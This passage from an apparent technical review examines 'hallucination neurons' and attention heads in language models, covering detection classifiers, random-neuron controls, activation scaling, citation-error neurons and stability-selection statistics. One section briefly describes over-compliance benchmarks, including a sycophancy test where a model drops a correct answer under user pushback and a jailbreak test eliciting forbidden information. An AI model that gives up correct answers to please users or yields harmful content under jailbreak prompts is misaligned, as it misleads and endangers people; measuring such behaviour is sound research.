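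| Model | Neurons kept | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001% | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
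| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The selected neurons did better than random ones in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The advantage was 14 to 20 points on TriviaQA and 8 to 15 points on NQ-Open. It also held on biomedical questions, which the classifier had never seen in training. Cavus and colleagues have since replicated the detection result on two Gemma models.

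The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where the classifier scored 43.1%, below both the random neurons and guessing. Gao and colleagues describe the advantage as consistent across all models and settings, which overlooks this case. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the neurons failed to rank the answers or the classifier's threshold was wrong for this dataset. AUROC would help distinguish the two.

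The very high scores on NonExist also call for caution, because the classifier may be detecting a difference in the form of the replies. The only faithful reply to a question about something that doesn't exist is to say so or to admit ignorance, which reads very differently from an invented name. Even random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral-7B.

### Whether other neurons carry the same signal

The selected neurons beat random neurons at this size, so they are an efficient choice. But a larger random set might predict just as well, so the result doesn't show that the other neurons lack the information. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) tested this in *NeuroActiSep* on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by the average difference in their contribution between hallucinated and truthful answers, measured at the last token of the prompt. For the ranking, they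 used a dataset of factual statements that paired each hallucinated example with a truthful one about the same type of fact, which limits shortcuts based on topic.

On TriviaQA, sets of 4 to 256 selected neurons beat random neurons from the same layers in every model, and the advantage was largest for the smallest sets. Sixteen selected neurons did better than a linear classifier on the whole residual stream at the last layer. The advantage disappeared with sets of several thousand neurons. On the dataset used for ranking, the selected neurons had AUROCs of 0.825, 0.738 and 0.753 in the three models, compared with averages of 0.829, 0.753 and 0.768 for random neurons. On TruthfulQA, selection did not help in Qwen2.5-7B at any set size.

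Derogar Odolou and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over many neurons. Their method scores neurons one at a time, so a large selected set may contain many near-duplicates. This would help explain why random sets did slightly better. An L1 fit might choose a more informative set of the same size. Even so, a random few thousand neurons contain about as much usable information as the top-ranked few thousand.

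Vankadaru and colleagues found a similar pattern within single layers. Selected neurons were better than random ones only in sets smaller than about 50, and random sets caught up at about 300. An L1 fit on one layer kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, or 15% to 27% of the layer, far more than Gao and colleagues kept in whole models. One likely reason is that the fits used about 21,000 answers, roughly ten times as many as Gao and colleagues used, and the same C gives a much weaker penalty per answer on a larger dataset.

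Their evidence for a widely spread signal is weaker than it looks, because they pooled four datasets with very different hallucination rates. PMC-LLaMA-7B hallucinated on about 75% of questions from one medical exam set but on only 7% of a set of automatically generated research questions. A classifier could score well by detecting which dataset a question came from, and a few hundred random neurons could easily contain that information. For this model, the pooled AUROC was 0.767, while classifiers trained and tested on one exam dataset scored 0.60 or less. This objection applies less to Llama-3.1-8B, whose classifiers scored between 0.79 and 0.97 within each dataset and 0.86 on the pooled data.

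### Transfer to other kinds of question

The three question-answering datasets in Gao and colleagues' tests all have short factual answers. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) covered a wider range, fitting L1 classifiers to five models in six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code vulnerabilities. The average AUROC was 0.783 when training and test questions came from the same domain, and 0.563 when they came from different ones. AUROC fell for all five models, by 0.16 to 0.29.

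Some classifiers did worse than guessing when applied to a different domain. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgements, so it usually rated correct answers as more likely to be hallucinated than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different hallucination neurons.

Another possible explanation is the format of the tasks. The financial task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence, and the code task is to judge whether a function is vulnerable, so a wrong answer is a misclassification rather than an invented fact and may be a single word. If most errors on one task are a wrong "yes" and most errors on another are a wrong "no", a neuron that responds to "yes" would predict errors on the first and correct answers on the second. The best transfers were between law and science, at about 0.70 and 0.72. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest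 that the two domains share a style of reasoning, but both datasets are also multiple-choice. Vaddi and Vaddi's version of CETT also doesn't divide by the layer's output, so it may depend more on the overall scale of activity in each task.

These results are consistent with the successful transfer from trivia to biomedical questions. Together they suggest that a set of neurons chosen on short factual questions is useful for other short factual questions, and that an analyst shouldn't assume more than that.

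### Scaling the neurons, and the over-compliance reading

Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons with positive coefficients do by multiplying their activations by a factor α between 0 and 3 while the model ran. A factor of 0 removes a neuron's contribution, 1 leaves it unchanged and 3 triples it. A neuron's CETT scales almost in proportion to α because one neuron is usually a tiny part of its layer's output. If a neuron's CETT is 0.01, tripling its activation changes the length of the layer's output by at most 2%, and the new CETT is between 0.029 and 0.031.

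Gao and colleagues suspected that these neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they seem to want at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a made-up answer is one way of satisfying a request for an answer. They measured how often the model complied on four benchmarks:

- FalseQA asks questions with a false premise, such as one about the feathers of cats. The model complies if it answers without correcting the premise.
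- FaithEval supplies a passage with fabricated information, and the model complies if it answers from the passage.
- The Sycophancy test challenges the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model complies if it abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
- The Jailbreak test pairs 390 forbidden questions with prompts designed to get around safety training, and the model complies if it gives harmful information.

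Compliance generally rose with α on all four. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of α, going from full suppression to triple strength raised compliance by roughly seven to nine points. The increase wasn't always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, sycophancy rose and then fell as α increased.

Scaling the neurons shifted behavior in the same direction across such different tests, which is the best evidence for the over-compliance reading. But Gao and colleagues report no random-neuron control for the scaling, although they used one for detection. Without it, the results don't rule out that tripling any similar set of neurons would weaken the model's ability to refuse or to correct a user. The control would only require repeating the same runs with a different list of neurons.

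FaithEval also complicates the link with hallucination. A model that answers from the supplied passage is faithful to its source, even when the passage is wrong. Suppressing the neurons made the models less likely to do this. That would count as an improvement in factual correctness, but also as more hallucination if hallucination is defined as departing from the source. The opposite change would be better for summarising documents.

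None of the four benchmarks measures errors on ordinary factual questions like those used to select the neurons. Later studies measured such errors directly, with discouraging results. Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the activations of their selected neurons in three models, on 200 held-out questions per domain. Setting the activations to zero changed the hallucination rate within a domain by only 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.32), and tripling them had a similarly small effect. Vankadaru and colleagues steered activations in 16 combinations of model and dataset, and targeted steering did not differ significantly from the controls in any of them. Several of those tests had fewer than 50 hallucinated examples, too few to detect a modest effect. In Cavus and colleagues' replication, suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by about two points.

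Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough for effective control. Their results and the later results are compatible if the neurons affect how readily a model goes along with a user but not whether it knows a fact. Testing this would require running the compliance benchmarks with a matched control.

### Signs of the neurons before instruction tuning

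Gao and colleagues also asked when these neurons appear. They applied the classifiers fitted to the instruction-tuned models, without retraining, to the corresponding base models, which had only been pre-trained. AUROC was above chance for all six models on all three factual datasets, and above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. The neurons' weights had changed less than average during instruction tuning. On a scale where 0.5 is average and 1 is the least change, the H-Neurons in Mistral-Small averaged 0.97.

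This is good evidence that the association between these neurons and wrong answers already exists after pre-training. It doesn't show that over-compliance also exists by then, because Gao and colleagues didn't run the scaling experiments on the base models.

### Neurons for fake citations

Chen and colleagues applied a more cautious version of the selection to a narrower problem, invented references. They asked nine models for references on 50 computer science topics, without access to a search engine. They checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) separately, first against a bibliographic database and then, in doubtful cases, using GPT-5.4-mini with web search. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 labels and agreed with them 93% of the time.

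Authors were the hardest field. When asked for 15 references at a time, no model got more than about 13% of author lists right. The models also seemed to represent errors differently from field to field. In Qwen2.5-32B, a linear classifier on the hidden states detected errors in the field it was trained on with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92, but scored only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields. This difference between fields was weaker in Mistral-Small-24B.

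For the neuron search, Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers of 27,648 neurons, or 1,769,472 in total. For each field, they averaged each neuron's CETT over the field's tokens and fitted an elastic net with an L1 share of 0.8. They then repeated the fit on 20 random halves of the data and kept neurons that had a positive coefficient and appeared in more than 60% of the fits. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. With shuffled labels, no neuron passed the 60% threshold, so this selection protects better against chance findings than a single L1 fit does.

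The neurons for different fields also tended to be in different parts of the network. The middle third contained 60% of the author neurons, while the first third contained 67% of the DOI neurons.

### What the citation interventions show

Chen and colleagues then multiplied the selected activations by 0, 0.5, 2 or 4 while the model wrote new references. The table shows what percentage of entries were correct in the field that each set of neurons was selected for.

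| Field | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons halved | Random neurons off | Selected neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 76.5 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 24.2 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 44.3 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 41.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Turning the neurons off raised accuracy by 6.5 points for titles and 6.2 for authors, made almost no difference for DOIs, and lowered accuracy by 2.0 points for years and 6.1 for venues. On average, accuracy rose by one point. The paper's abstract says suppression improves performance across fields, but these figures don't support that.

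The sample was also small, with about 100 references per condition (two citation styles, ten topics and five references per prompt). If the references were independent, the standard error of the improvement for titles or authors would be about 5.7 points, nearly as large as the improvement.

Chen and colleagues tested the effects with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, treating the five fields as five pairs. Amplification gave p = 0.031, the smallest one-sided p-value possible with five pairs (1/2⁵). The test gives this value whenever all five pairs change in the same direction, whatever the size of the changes. Turning off random neurons also lowered the scores in all five fields and gave the same p-value. Chen and colleagues don't report the test for suppression against the unchanged model, but the figures in the table give a p of about 0.31.

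They rely instead on the comparison with random neurons, in which suppressing the selected neurons did better in four of the five fields (p = 0.062). Much of that advantage arises because the control did poorly. For titles, the gap between selected and random neurons is 22.9 points, and 16.4 of those come from the drop caused by removing the random neurons. That drop is surprisingly large for removing so few neurons from a model with 1.77 million. In Vaddi and Vaddi's experiments, scaling random neurons had practically no effect. Repeating the test with more topics, and with random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones, would show whether the drop is real.

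Amplification had larger effects, but Chen and colleagues didn't amplify random neurons as a control. Quadrupling the title neurons reduced accuracy to 4.7% for titles, zero for authors and 2.4% for DOIs. That looks more like a general breakdown in recalling references than an effect specific to titles, even though the output was still in the right format. Quadrupling the DOI neurons had the most selective effect, lowering DOI accuracy by 16.5 points and raising accuracy for years and venues.

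Suppression wasn't clearly specific to a field either. Turning off the year neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2%, almost as much as turning off the author neurons did. Turning off the title neurons raised year accuracy to 54.5%, while turning off the year neurons lowered it. Chen and colleagues suggest that neurons for different fields share some functions, but with about 100 references per condition, differences of this size could also be noise.

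The regression and subsampling found neurons reliably associated with citation errors. There is suggestive evidence that suppressing these neurons reduces errors in titles and authors, but no evidence that it does so in the other three fields.

### What carries over to heads

The random baseline also works for heads, and studies of heads should use it more often. An analyst can compare 15 selected heads with many random sets of 15 from the same layers, then repeat the comparison for larger sets. If random sets do as well as selected ones at 50 heads, the selected 15 are a convenient summary of a signal that many heads share. In the earlier finding, one random head per layer detected false statements almost as well as the best head in each layer, which suggests that this will often happen.

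CETT can also be adapted to heads by dividing the length of one head's output by the length of the combined output of all the heads in its layer. This gives one number per head and token and, unlike attention weights, accounts for the value vectors. It would have the same problem with outputs that cancel each other out.

The contrast between answer tokens and other tokens is useful for heads too, but it is safer to fit the regression on answer tokens alone, so that it doesn't select heads for detecting where the answer is. The analyst can then check separately whether the selected heads behave differently on other tokens.

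The sparsity figures for neurons don't carry over to heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, 0.1% of the heads is a single head, so a claim that "less than 0.1%" of components predict hallucination has no useful equivalent. The statistical problem is milder for heads, since a dataset of 2,000 answers outnumbers the heads in most small models. Refitting on many subsamples also takes much less computation, so there is little excuse for reporting heads from a single fit. But heads can still be strongly correlated, even though there are fewer of them.

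A positive coefficient means less for a head than for a neuron. A neuron's output is always a multiple of one fixed vector, so scaling its activation can change only the output's size and sign. A head's output depends on which tokens it attends to, so it can point in very different directions on different questions. Even if a head's output is larger during hallucination, turning the head off may remove something helpful on some questions and something harmful on others.

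Turning off a head is also a much larger intervention than turning off a neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer has 32 heads and 14,336 neurons. Turning off a few heads is therefore more likely to have a measurable effect, so the weak results for neurons don't imply weak results for heads. But it is also more likely to disrupt unrelated abilities, which makes a matched control even more important for heads.

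## Checking whether the selected set is stable and unique

A short list of heads can predict hallucination well even if many other lists would too. A list is stable if a fresh sample of questions leads to nearly the same heads. It is unique if no other heads could replace the selected ones and predict as well. A list can be stable without being unique, because one head may predict slightly better than a near-duplicate in every sample.

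### Why the lasso keeps one of two similar heads

The invented heads (14, 7) and (13, 2) both respond when an earlier layer fails to retrieve a fact. If their features have a correlation of 0.95, and each has a true correlation of 0.20 with the label, then in a sample of 1,000 answers the difference between their measured correlations with the label will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The measured correlations might be 0.205 and 0.195.

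In the least-squares version of the lasso with λ = 0.10, head (14, 7) gets a coefficient of 0.205 − 0.10 = 0.105. The remaining correlation for head (13, 2) is 0.195 − 0.95 × 0.105 = 0.095, which is just below λ, so its coefficient is exactly zero. If the two correlations swap in the next sample, (13, 2) gets 0.105 and (14, 7) gets zero.

Over many samples of this size, the lasso would keep only one of the two heads about 60% of the time. The classifier's AUROC would barely change from one sample to the next, even when the selected head did, so checking AUROC would not detect these changes in selection.

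Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, write that the lasso tends to take one variable from a highly correlated group and "does not care which one is selected". A squared penalty spreads the weight instead, as these fits to the same two heads show:

| Penalty | Coefficient of (14, 7) | Coefficient of (13, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.203 | 0.003 |
| L1, strength 0.10 | 0.105 | 0 |
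| Squared, strength 0.10 | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| Elastic net, 0.10 of each | 0.082 | 0.015 |

The elastic net would keep both heads in about 86% of samples, compared with about 40% for the lasso. Zou and Hastie prove a limit on how much the elastic net's coefficients for two features can differ when they have the same sign. The limit is proportional to √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the features, and it shrinks as the squared penalty gets stronger. Raising the correlation from 0.95 to 0.99 divides the limit by 2.2.

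### Measuring overlap with the Jaccard similarity

The simplest check is to refit the regression on resampled data and compare the lists of selected heads. The Jaccard similarity of two lists is the number of heads they share divided by the number of distinct heads across both. Two lists of ten that share six heads contain 14 distinct heads, so their similarity is 6/14, or 0.43, which looks low for lists that share more than half their entries.

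The similarity expected by chance depends on the lengths of the lists. Two random lists of ten from 1,024 heads would have a similarity of about 0.005, but two random lists of 500 would have about 0.32. Unequal lengths also limit the similarity. If one fit keeps ten heads and another keeps the same ten plus 30 more, the similarity is only 0.25.

A bootstrap sample is drawn from the original answers with replacement and is the same size as the original dataset, so it contains about 63% of the distinct answers, some of them repeated. The analyst has to keep all copies of an answer in the same cross-validation fold. Otherwise the regression is tested on answers it was trained on, and cross-validation will choose a penalty that is too weak.

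Any two bootstrap samples share many answers, so a chance association in the original data can recur in both. The right baseline is therefore the similarity between the heads selected in different bootstrap samples after the labels have been shuffled once. This may be well above the similarity between random lists of heads. Splitting the questions into two halves gives a stricter test because the halves share no answers, though each fit then has less data.

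Vaddi and Vaddi refitted each of their neuron classifiers with five random seeds. Similarity between fits averaged 0.467 over 60 experiments (range 0.351 to 0.640). For lists of equal length, 0.467 means that two fits share about 64% of their neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi take this moderate agreement as confirmation that the neurons reflect real signal rather than a particular random initialisation. But the penalised loss has no false minima where a solver could get stuck, so fully converged fits to the same data should agree almost completely. The disagreement must come from different data splits or from solvers that stopped early, and both are weaker tests of stability than using new questions.

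### Stability selection

Stability selection turns resampling into a selection rule. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Draw a random half of the answers, without replacement.
2. Fit the lasso to that half and record which heads it keeps. A convenient rule is to lower λ until a fixed number of heads, q, have entered the model.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
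4. For each head, compute the share of fits that kept it.
5. Select every head whose share is at least a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

One test of stability selection used data on vitamin production in a bacterium, with 115 samples and 4,088 genes. The researchers shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so only those six could carry real information. A lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 of the shuffled genes. In stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled. An analyst could run the same test on attention heads by shuffling the values of most heads across the samples.

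The procedure also comes with a bound on false selections. If V is the number of uninformative heads that it selects, p is the total number of heads, and q is the average number kept per fit, then

E[V] ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

The square comes from pairing the fits, with the two fits in each pair run on separate halves of the data. Suppose there are 50 pairs and π = 0.6. A head that passes was kept in at least 60 of the 100 fits, so it must have been kept in both fits of at least 10 pairs, a fraction of 2π − 1 = 0.2. If an uninformative head has a probability of at most q/p of being kept in one fit, it has a probability of at most (q/p)² of being kept in both fits of a pair. Its probability of passing is then at most (q/p)² / (2π − 1), and summing over p heads gives the bound.

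For a model with 1,024 heads, the bound stays below one false selection only if each fit keeps at most 14 heads at π = 0.6, or 28 at π = 0.9. If a fit keeps 40 heads, the bound is 7.8 at π = 0.6 and 2.0 at π = 0.9. With 1.77 million neurons and π = 0.6, the limit is 594 neurons per fit.

Chen and colleagues applied the bound to their citation neurons with a threshold of 60% and concluded that the expected number of false discoveries was well below one. This holds if the fits kept far fewer than 594 neurons on average; at 300, the bound is 0.25. Their use of only 20 half-samples is a weakness, because a neuron that the fits would keep half the time in the long run has about a 13% chance of being kept in more than 60% of 20 fits.

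*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises making q large enough for a fit to include every informative variable. If 30 heads carry separate information about hallucination, a fit limited to 14 heads can't include them all, and some may never reach the threshold.

### What the bound assumes

Meinshausen and Bühlmann assume that the rows of data are independent. Ten sampled answers to the same question aren't independent, so the analyst should subsample by question and keep all the answers to each question drawn. Meinshausen and Bühlmann also make the mild assumption that the lasso does no worse than random guessing.

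Meinshausen and Bühlmann's strongest assumption is that the uninformative variables are exchangeable, meaning roughly that the lasso treats them all alike. Heads probably violate it. An uninformative head that correlates with several informative ones will enter the model more often than an isolated one, and if it enters in nearly every fit, it will pass even a high threshold. They report that their bound on false selections still held up well on real data. Their randomised lasso partly addresses the problem by giving each variable a random penalty in each fit, so that such a head doesn't always enter the model. In the vitamin data, the randomised lasso ranked all six unshuffled genes above every shuffled one.

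Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed the exchangeability assumption by instead bounding the number of variables in the selected set that a single fit is unlikely to select, whether or not those variables are informative. They split the data into pairs of separate halves and recommend using 50 pairs. Their bound holds for any number of pairs, while the original theorem strictly requires every possible half-sample.

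They also derive tighter bounds. One assumes that, for each variable with a low selection probability, the share of pairs in which both halves select it has a single-peaked distribution. With 50 pairs and 1,024 heads, this bound raises the limit on heads selected per fit from 14 to 19 at a threshold of 0.6, and from 28 to 48 at 0.9. In their simulations, the method found somewhat fewer of the real signals when neighbouring variables had correlations of 0.75 or more.

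### Correlated heads split the vote

These bounds don't show which of several correlated heads matters. If heads (14, 7) and (13, 2) both respond to the same failed retrieval, both are informative, so selecting either one is not a false selection. The bounds also don't limit how many informative heads the procedure misses, and correlation makes such misses more likely.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, analyze a simple case in which an unobserved signal drives the outcome. The analyst has two equally good noisy copies of that signal, plus a third variable with a weaker, independent effect. They prove that as the sample grows and the copies become nearly identical, one copy enters the lasso path first and the weaker variable second, with each copy coming first about half the time. If each fit keeps two variables, each copy is therefore selected in about 50% of fits,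 while the weaker variable's selection frequency approaches 100%. A threshold of 60% would drop both copies of the stronger signal and keep the weaker variable.

The problem gets worse with more copies. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 observations of 100 variables, including ten copies of a strong signal and ten weaker independent signals. The copies had lower selection frequencies than many of the weaker variables, although any one copy would have been the best single predictor. Similarly, if a failed retrieval shows up in ten heads, each head's selection frequency could be too low for it to appear in the results.

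Their solution is to group the correlated variables first and count a fit as selecting a group if it keeps at least one member. In the two-copy case, the pair's selection frequency then approaches 100%. The same error bounds apply to groups as to single variables. They hold for any grouping, but the result is useful only if the groups make sense.

### Five diagnostics applied to H-Neurons

Cavus and colleagues tested whether the hallucination neurons that Gao and colleagues reported are stable and unique. They used Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B, on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, and fitted the L1 classifier with C = 1. The classifier kept between two and ten of the 348,160 neurons.

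Detection worked, but better on some datasets than others. Gemma's AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, and MedGemma's was slightly lower on each. Cavus and colleagues say that Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ results exceed the original ones, but they compare how far AUROC exceeds 0.5 with how far the original accuracy exceeded that of random neurons. These are different quantities, so the comparison shows only that detection replicates.

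They then proposed five diagnostics, each with a rough level at which to doubt that a set is localised:

- **Correlation:** more than about 30% of the selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7, in either direction, with an unselected neuron.
- **Bootstrap stability:** the mean Jaccard similarity over at least five bootstrap fits is below 0.7.
- **Agreement with a squared penalty:** fewer than half of the selected neurons are among the same number of top-ranked neurons in an L2 fit.
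- **Control intervention:** changing random neurons from the same layers has the same effect.
- **Overlap across datasets and models:** independent fits share almost no neurons.

Gemma's neurons fell short on the first three in every dataset:

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Strongly correlated with an unselected neuron | Bootstrap Jaccard | Overlap with L2 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
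| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a strongly correlated partner outside the set. But the model has so many neurons that most of them might have such a partner, and Cavus and colleagues give no figure for random neurons. A correlation of 0.7 also means two neurons share only about half their variance, so the partner might not predict as well.

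The bootstrap result is more informative. Similarities of 0.45 to 0.69 are far above the near-zero similarity expected between random lists from 348,160 neurons, so the fits repeatedly select some of the same neurons. But the similarities are too low to treat any one list as definitive. Five bootstrap fits also give only ten pairs to average, and with lists as short as four neurons, adding or removing one changes the similarity a lot.

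The TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons, the TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists shared one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists shared none. MedGemma is a fine-tuned version of Gemma, so the same number refers to the same neuron in both models. Gemma's TriviaQA list and MedGemma's BioASQ list had three neurons in common, and one of these, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also on Gemma's BioASQ list.

Cavus and colleagues report very small p-values for these overlaps, but they compare the overlaps with random draws from all 348,160 neurons. Against that baseline, even one shared neuron is significant (p = 0.0001), so the p-values show little more than that the overlaps are not pure chance.

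The classifiers nevertheless transferred between datasets. The one trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, and the one trained on BioASQ had 0.646 on NQ-Open, even though the independent fits on those datasets had no neurons in common. One would expect this if many neurons carry a shared signal and each fit selects a different few of them. The lack of overlap between van Dijk's lists of heads could have the same explanation.

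Even when the ranking transferred, the classifier wasn't always a usable detector. The BioASQ classifier's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on the two classes, was about 0.50 on both other datasets, no better than guessing, evidently because its threshold didn't suit them.

### An intervention that points the wrong way

Cavus and colleagues also scaled the selected neurons' activations while the model answered 500 held-out questions, and repeated this with five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

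| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

They interpret the statistically significant drops in accuracy after suppression (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026) as support for the original causal claim. But suppressing a cause of wrong answers should raise accuracy, and here accuracy fell. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy, so there is no sign that errors rise and fall with the neurons' activity.

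The comparison with random neurons is also weaker than the p-values suggest, because the test compares suppression with the unchanged model. On TriviaQA, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, leaving a gap of one point between random and selected neurons, or about five questions in 500. On BioASQ, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a bigger change than suppressing the selected neurons caused.

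Two choices in the set-up might explain the drop. Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero coefficient, so the set may include some that are more active on correct answers, and turning those off could lower accuracy. They also counted refusals as incorrect, so accuracy could fall if suppression made the model decline more often, even if it invented fewer answers. Reporting wrong answers and refusals separately would distinguish these explanations.

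Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons detect hallucination and have a measurable effect as a group, but aren't a unique location for it. The claims about detection and uniqueness are well supported for these models, but the group effect went in the unexpected direction. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that both models belong to one family, that the cut-offs for the diagnostics are rules of thumb, and that they didn't turn off neurons individually or check whether the intervention damaged the model's general abilities.

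### A checklist for heads

The same diagnostics take less computation for heads, since 1,024 heads have only about 524,000 pairwise correlations. They are worth computing for each model and feature, because the results vary. Guo and colleagues found strong correlations between the predictions of heads in the same layer, but Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found that head outputs were nearly uncorrelated in the last fifth of an image encoder's layers. They scored heads individually to find those that process text in images, and the rankings from different random samples of one or two thousand images had correlations of at least 0.90. Scoring heads individually avoids splitting weight among correlated heads, so it provides a useful comparison for a list of heads selected by L1 regression.

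For one feature per head, a reasonable procedure is:

1. **Group the heads before using the labels.** Remove the effect of answer length from each feature, then cluster the heads so that every pair within a cluster has a correlation of at least 0.7 in absolute value. Requiring this of every pair prevents a chain of moderate correlations from joining most of the network into one cluster. Repeat with 0.9 to see how much the grouping matters.
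2. **Fix the threshold and the size of each fit.** In the bound, p is now the number of clusters and q the average number of clusters that a fit selects. If 1,024 heads form 300 clusters, the bound stays below one at π = 0.9 with up to 15 clusters per fit, and at π = 0.6 with up to seven.
3. **Fit 50 pairs of halves.** Split by question, with a similar hallucination rate in both halves. Lower λ until the chosen number of clusters has entered, instead of reusing the C from the full dataset.
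4. **Record two frequencies.** One is how often the fits keep each head, and the other is how often they keep at least one head from each cluster.
5. **Compute the Jaccard similarity between the two halves of each pair,** for heads and for clusters, and repeat it with shuffled labels.
6. **Compare the list with an L2 or elastic-net fit.** If the heads differ but come from the same clusters, correlation explains the disagreement.
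7. **Swap each selected head for its closest neighbour in the cluster,** refit on the training data, and score held-out answers. If AUROC doesn't fall, the data give no reason to prefer the original head.
8. **Repeat the selection on a second dataset,** and test each classifier on the other dataset as well as comparing the lists.

An invented result shows how to read the two frequencies:

| Cluster | How often the fits keep the cluster | How often they keep each head |
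|---|---|---|
| (14, 7), (13, 2), (16, 20) | 97% | 41%, 35%, 30% |
| (20, 3), (20, 11) | 95% | 93%, 4% |
| (5, 9) | 48% | 48% |

With a threshold of 0.9 on single heads, stability selection would return only (20, 3) and miss the most reliable signal in the data. Counting how often the fits select any head from a cluster recovers that signal, but doesn't show that (14, 7) is the head responsible. In the second cluster, the fits consistently select one head over the others. The evidence for (5, 9) is too weak to report it as selected.

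It is therefore better to report the whole cluster, listing its members, its selection frequency and that of each head. If a later analysis needs one number per cluster, Faletto and Bien suggest averaging the members' features, weighted by how often the fits selected each one. Heads with negative correlations need their signs aligned before averaging.

Features in the same cluster behave alike, but the heads they come from may still do different things in the model. Two heads with almost interchangeable attention features can write very different outputs, so turning off one could change the model's answers while turning off the other leaves them unchanged.

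## Regressing outcomes on random knockouts of heads

The second regression design can separate heads with nearly identical features because the analyst switches heads off at random and uses a lasso to estimate how removing each one affects the model's performance.

No published study appears to have used a hallucination rate as the outcome. The existing experiments measured mathematics, coding, swearing, rhyming, history questions and object recognition.

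### The linear system

For run i, Bair and colleagues model the outcome as

yᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ Φᵢⱼ xⱼ + εᵢ

where yᵢ is the model's accuracy in that run, Φᵢⱼ is 1 if head j is off and 0 if it is on, and β₀ is the accuracy with every head on. The unknown xⱼ is the change in accuracy from removing head j, and εᵢ is whatever the sum doesn't explain. Suppose the intact model scores 80%, removing head A costs 30 points and removing head B costs 10. A run without A, B and 18 irrelevant heads should then score about 40%.

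With M runs, the lasso chooses β₀ and the xⱼ to minimise

(1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼ xⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

Bair and colleagues then select the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

The method assumes sparsity and additivity. Sparsity means that only a few heads matter much for the task. Additivity means that the effect of removing several heads is about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The regression treats any interaction between heads as part of the noise term εᵢ.

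If both hold, results from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, suggest that far fewer runs are needed than there are heads. The number grows roughly as k log(N/k), where N is the number of heads and k is the number that matter, multiplied by a constant the formula doesn't specify. Before applying that constant, the figure is about 27 for five heads out of 1,024, and about 40 for five out of the 16,128 heads in the largest Llama 3 model. Testing heads one at a time would take one run per head. The saving depends on sparsity, and with 100 important heads out of 1,024 the figure rises to 233.

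### Why random knockouts avoid confounding

In observational data, a head's feature varies with the difficulty, topic and length of the question, and with the features of other heads. The invented head (14, 7) predicted hallucination only because its attention changed when an earlier layer failed to retrieve a fact. A knockout run turns heads off at random, so whether (14, 7) is off can't depend on any of these things. If accuracy is lower in the runs without a head, either the removal or chance caused the drop. Since (14, 7) has no effect on the answers, its coefficient should be close to zero.

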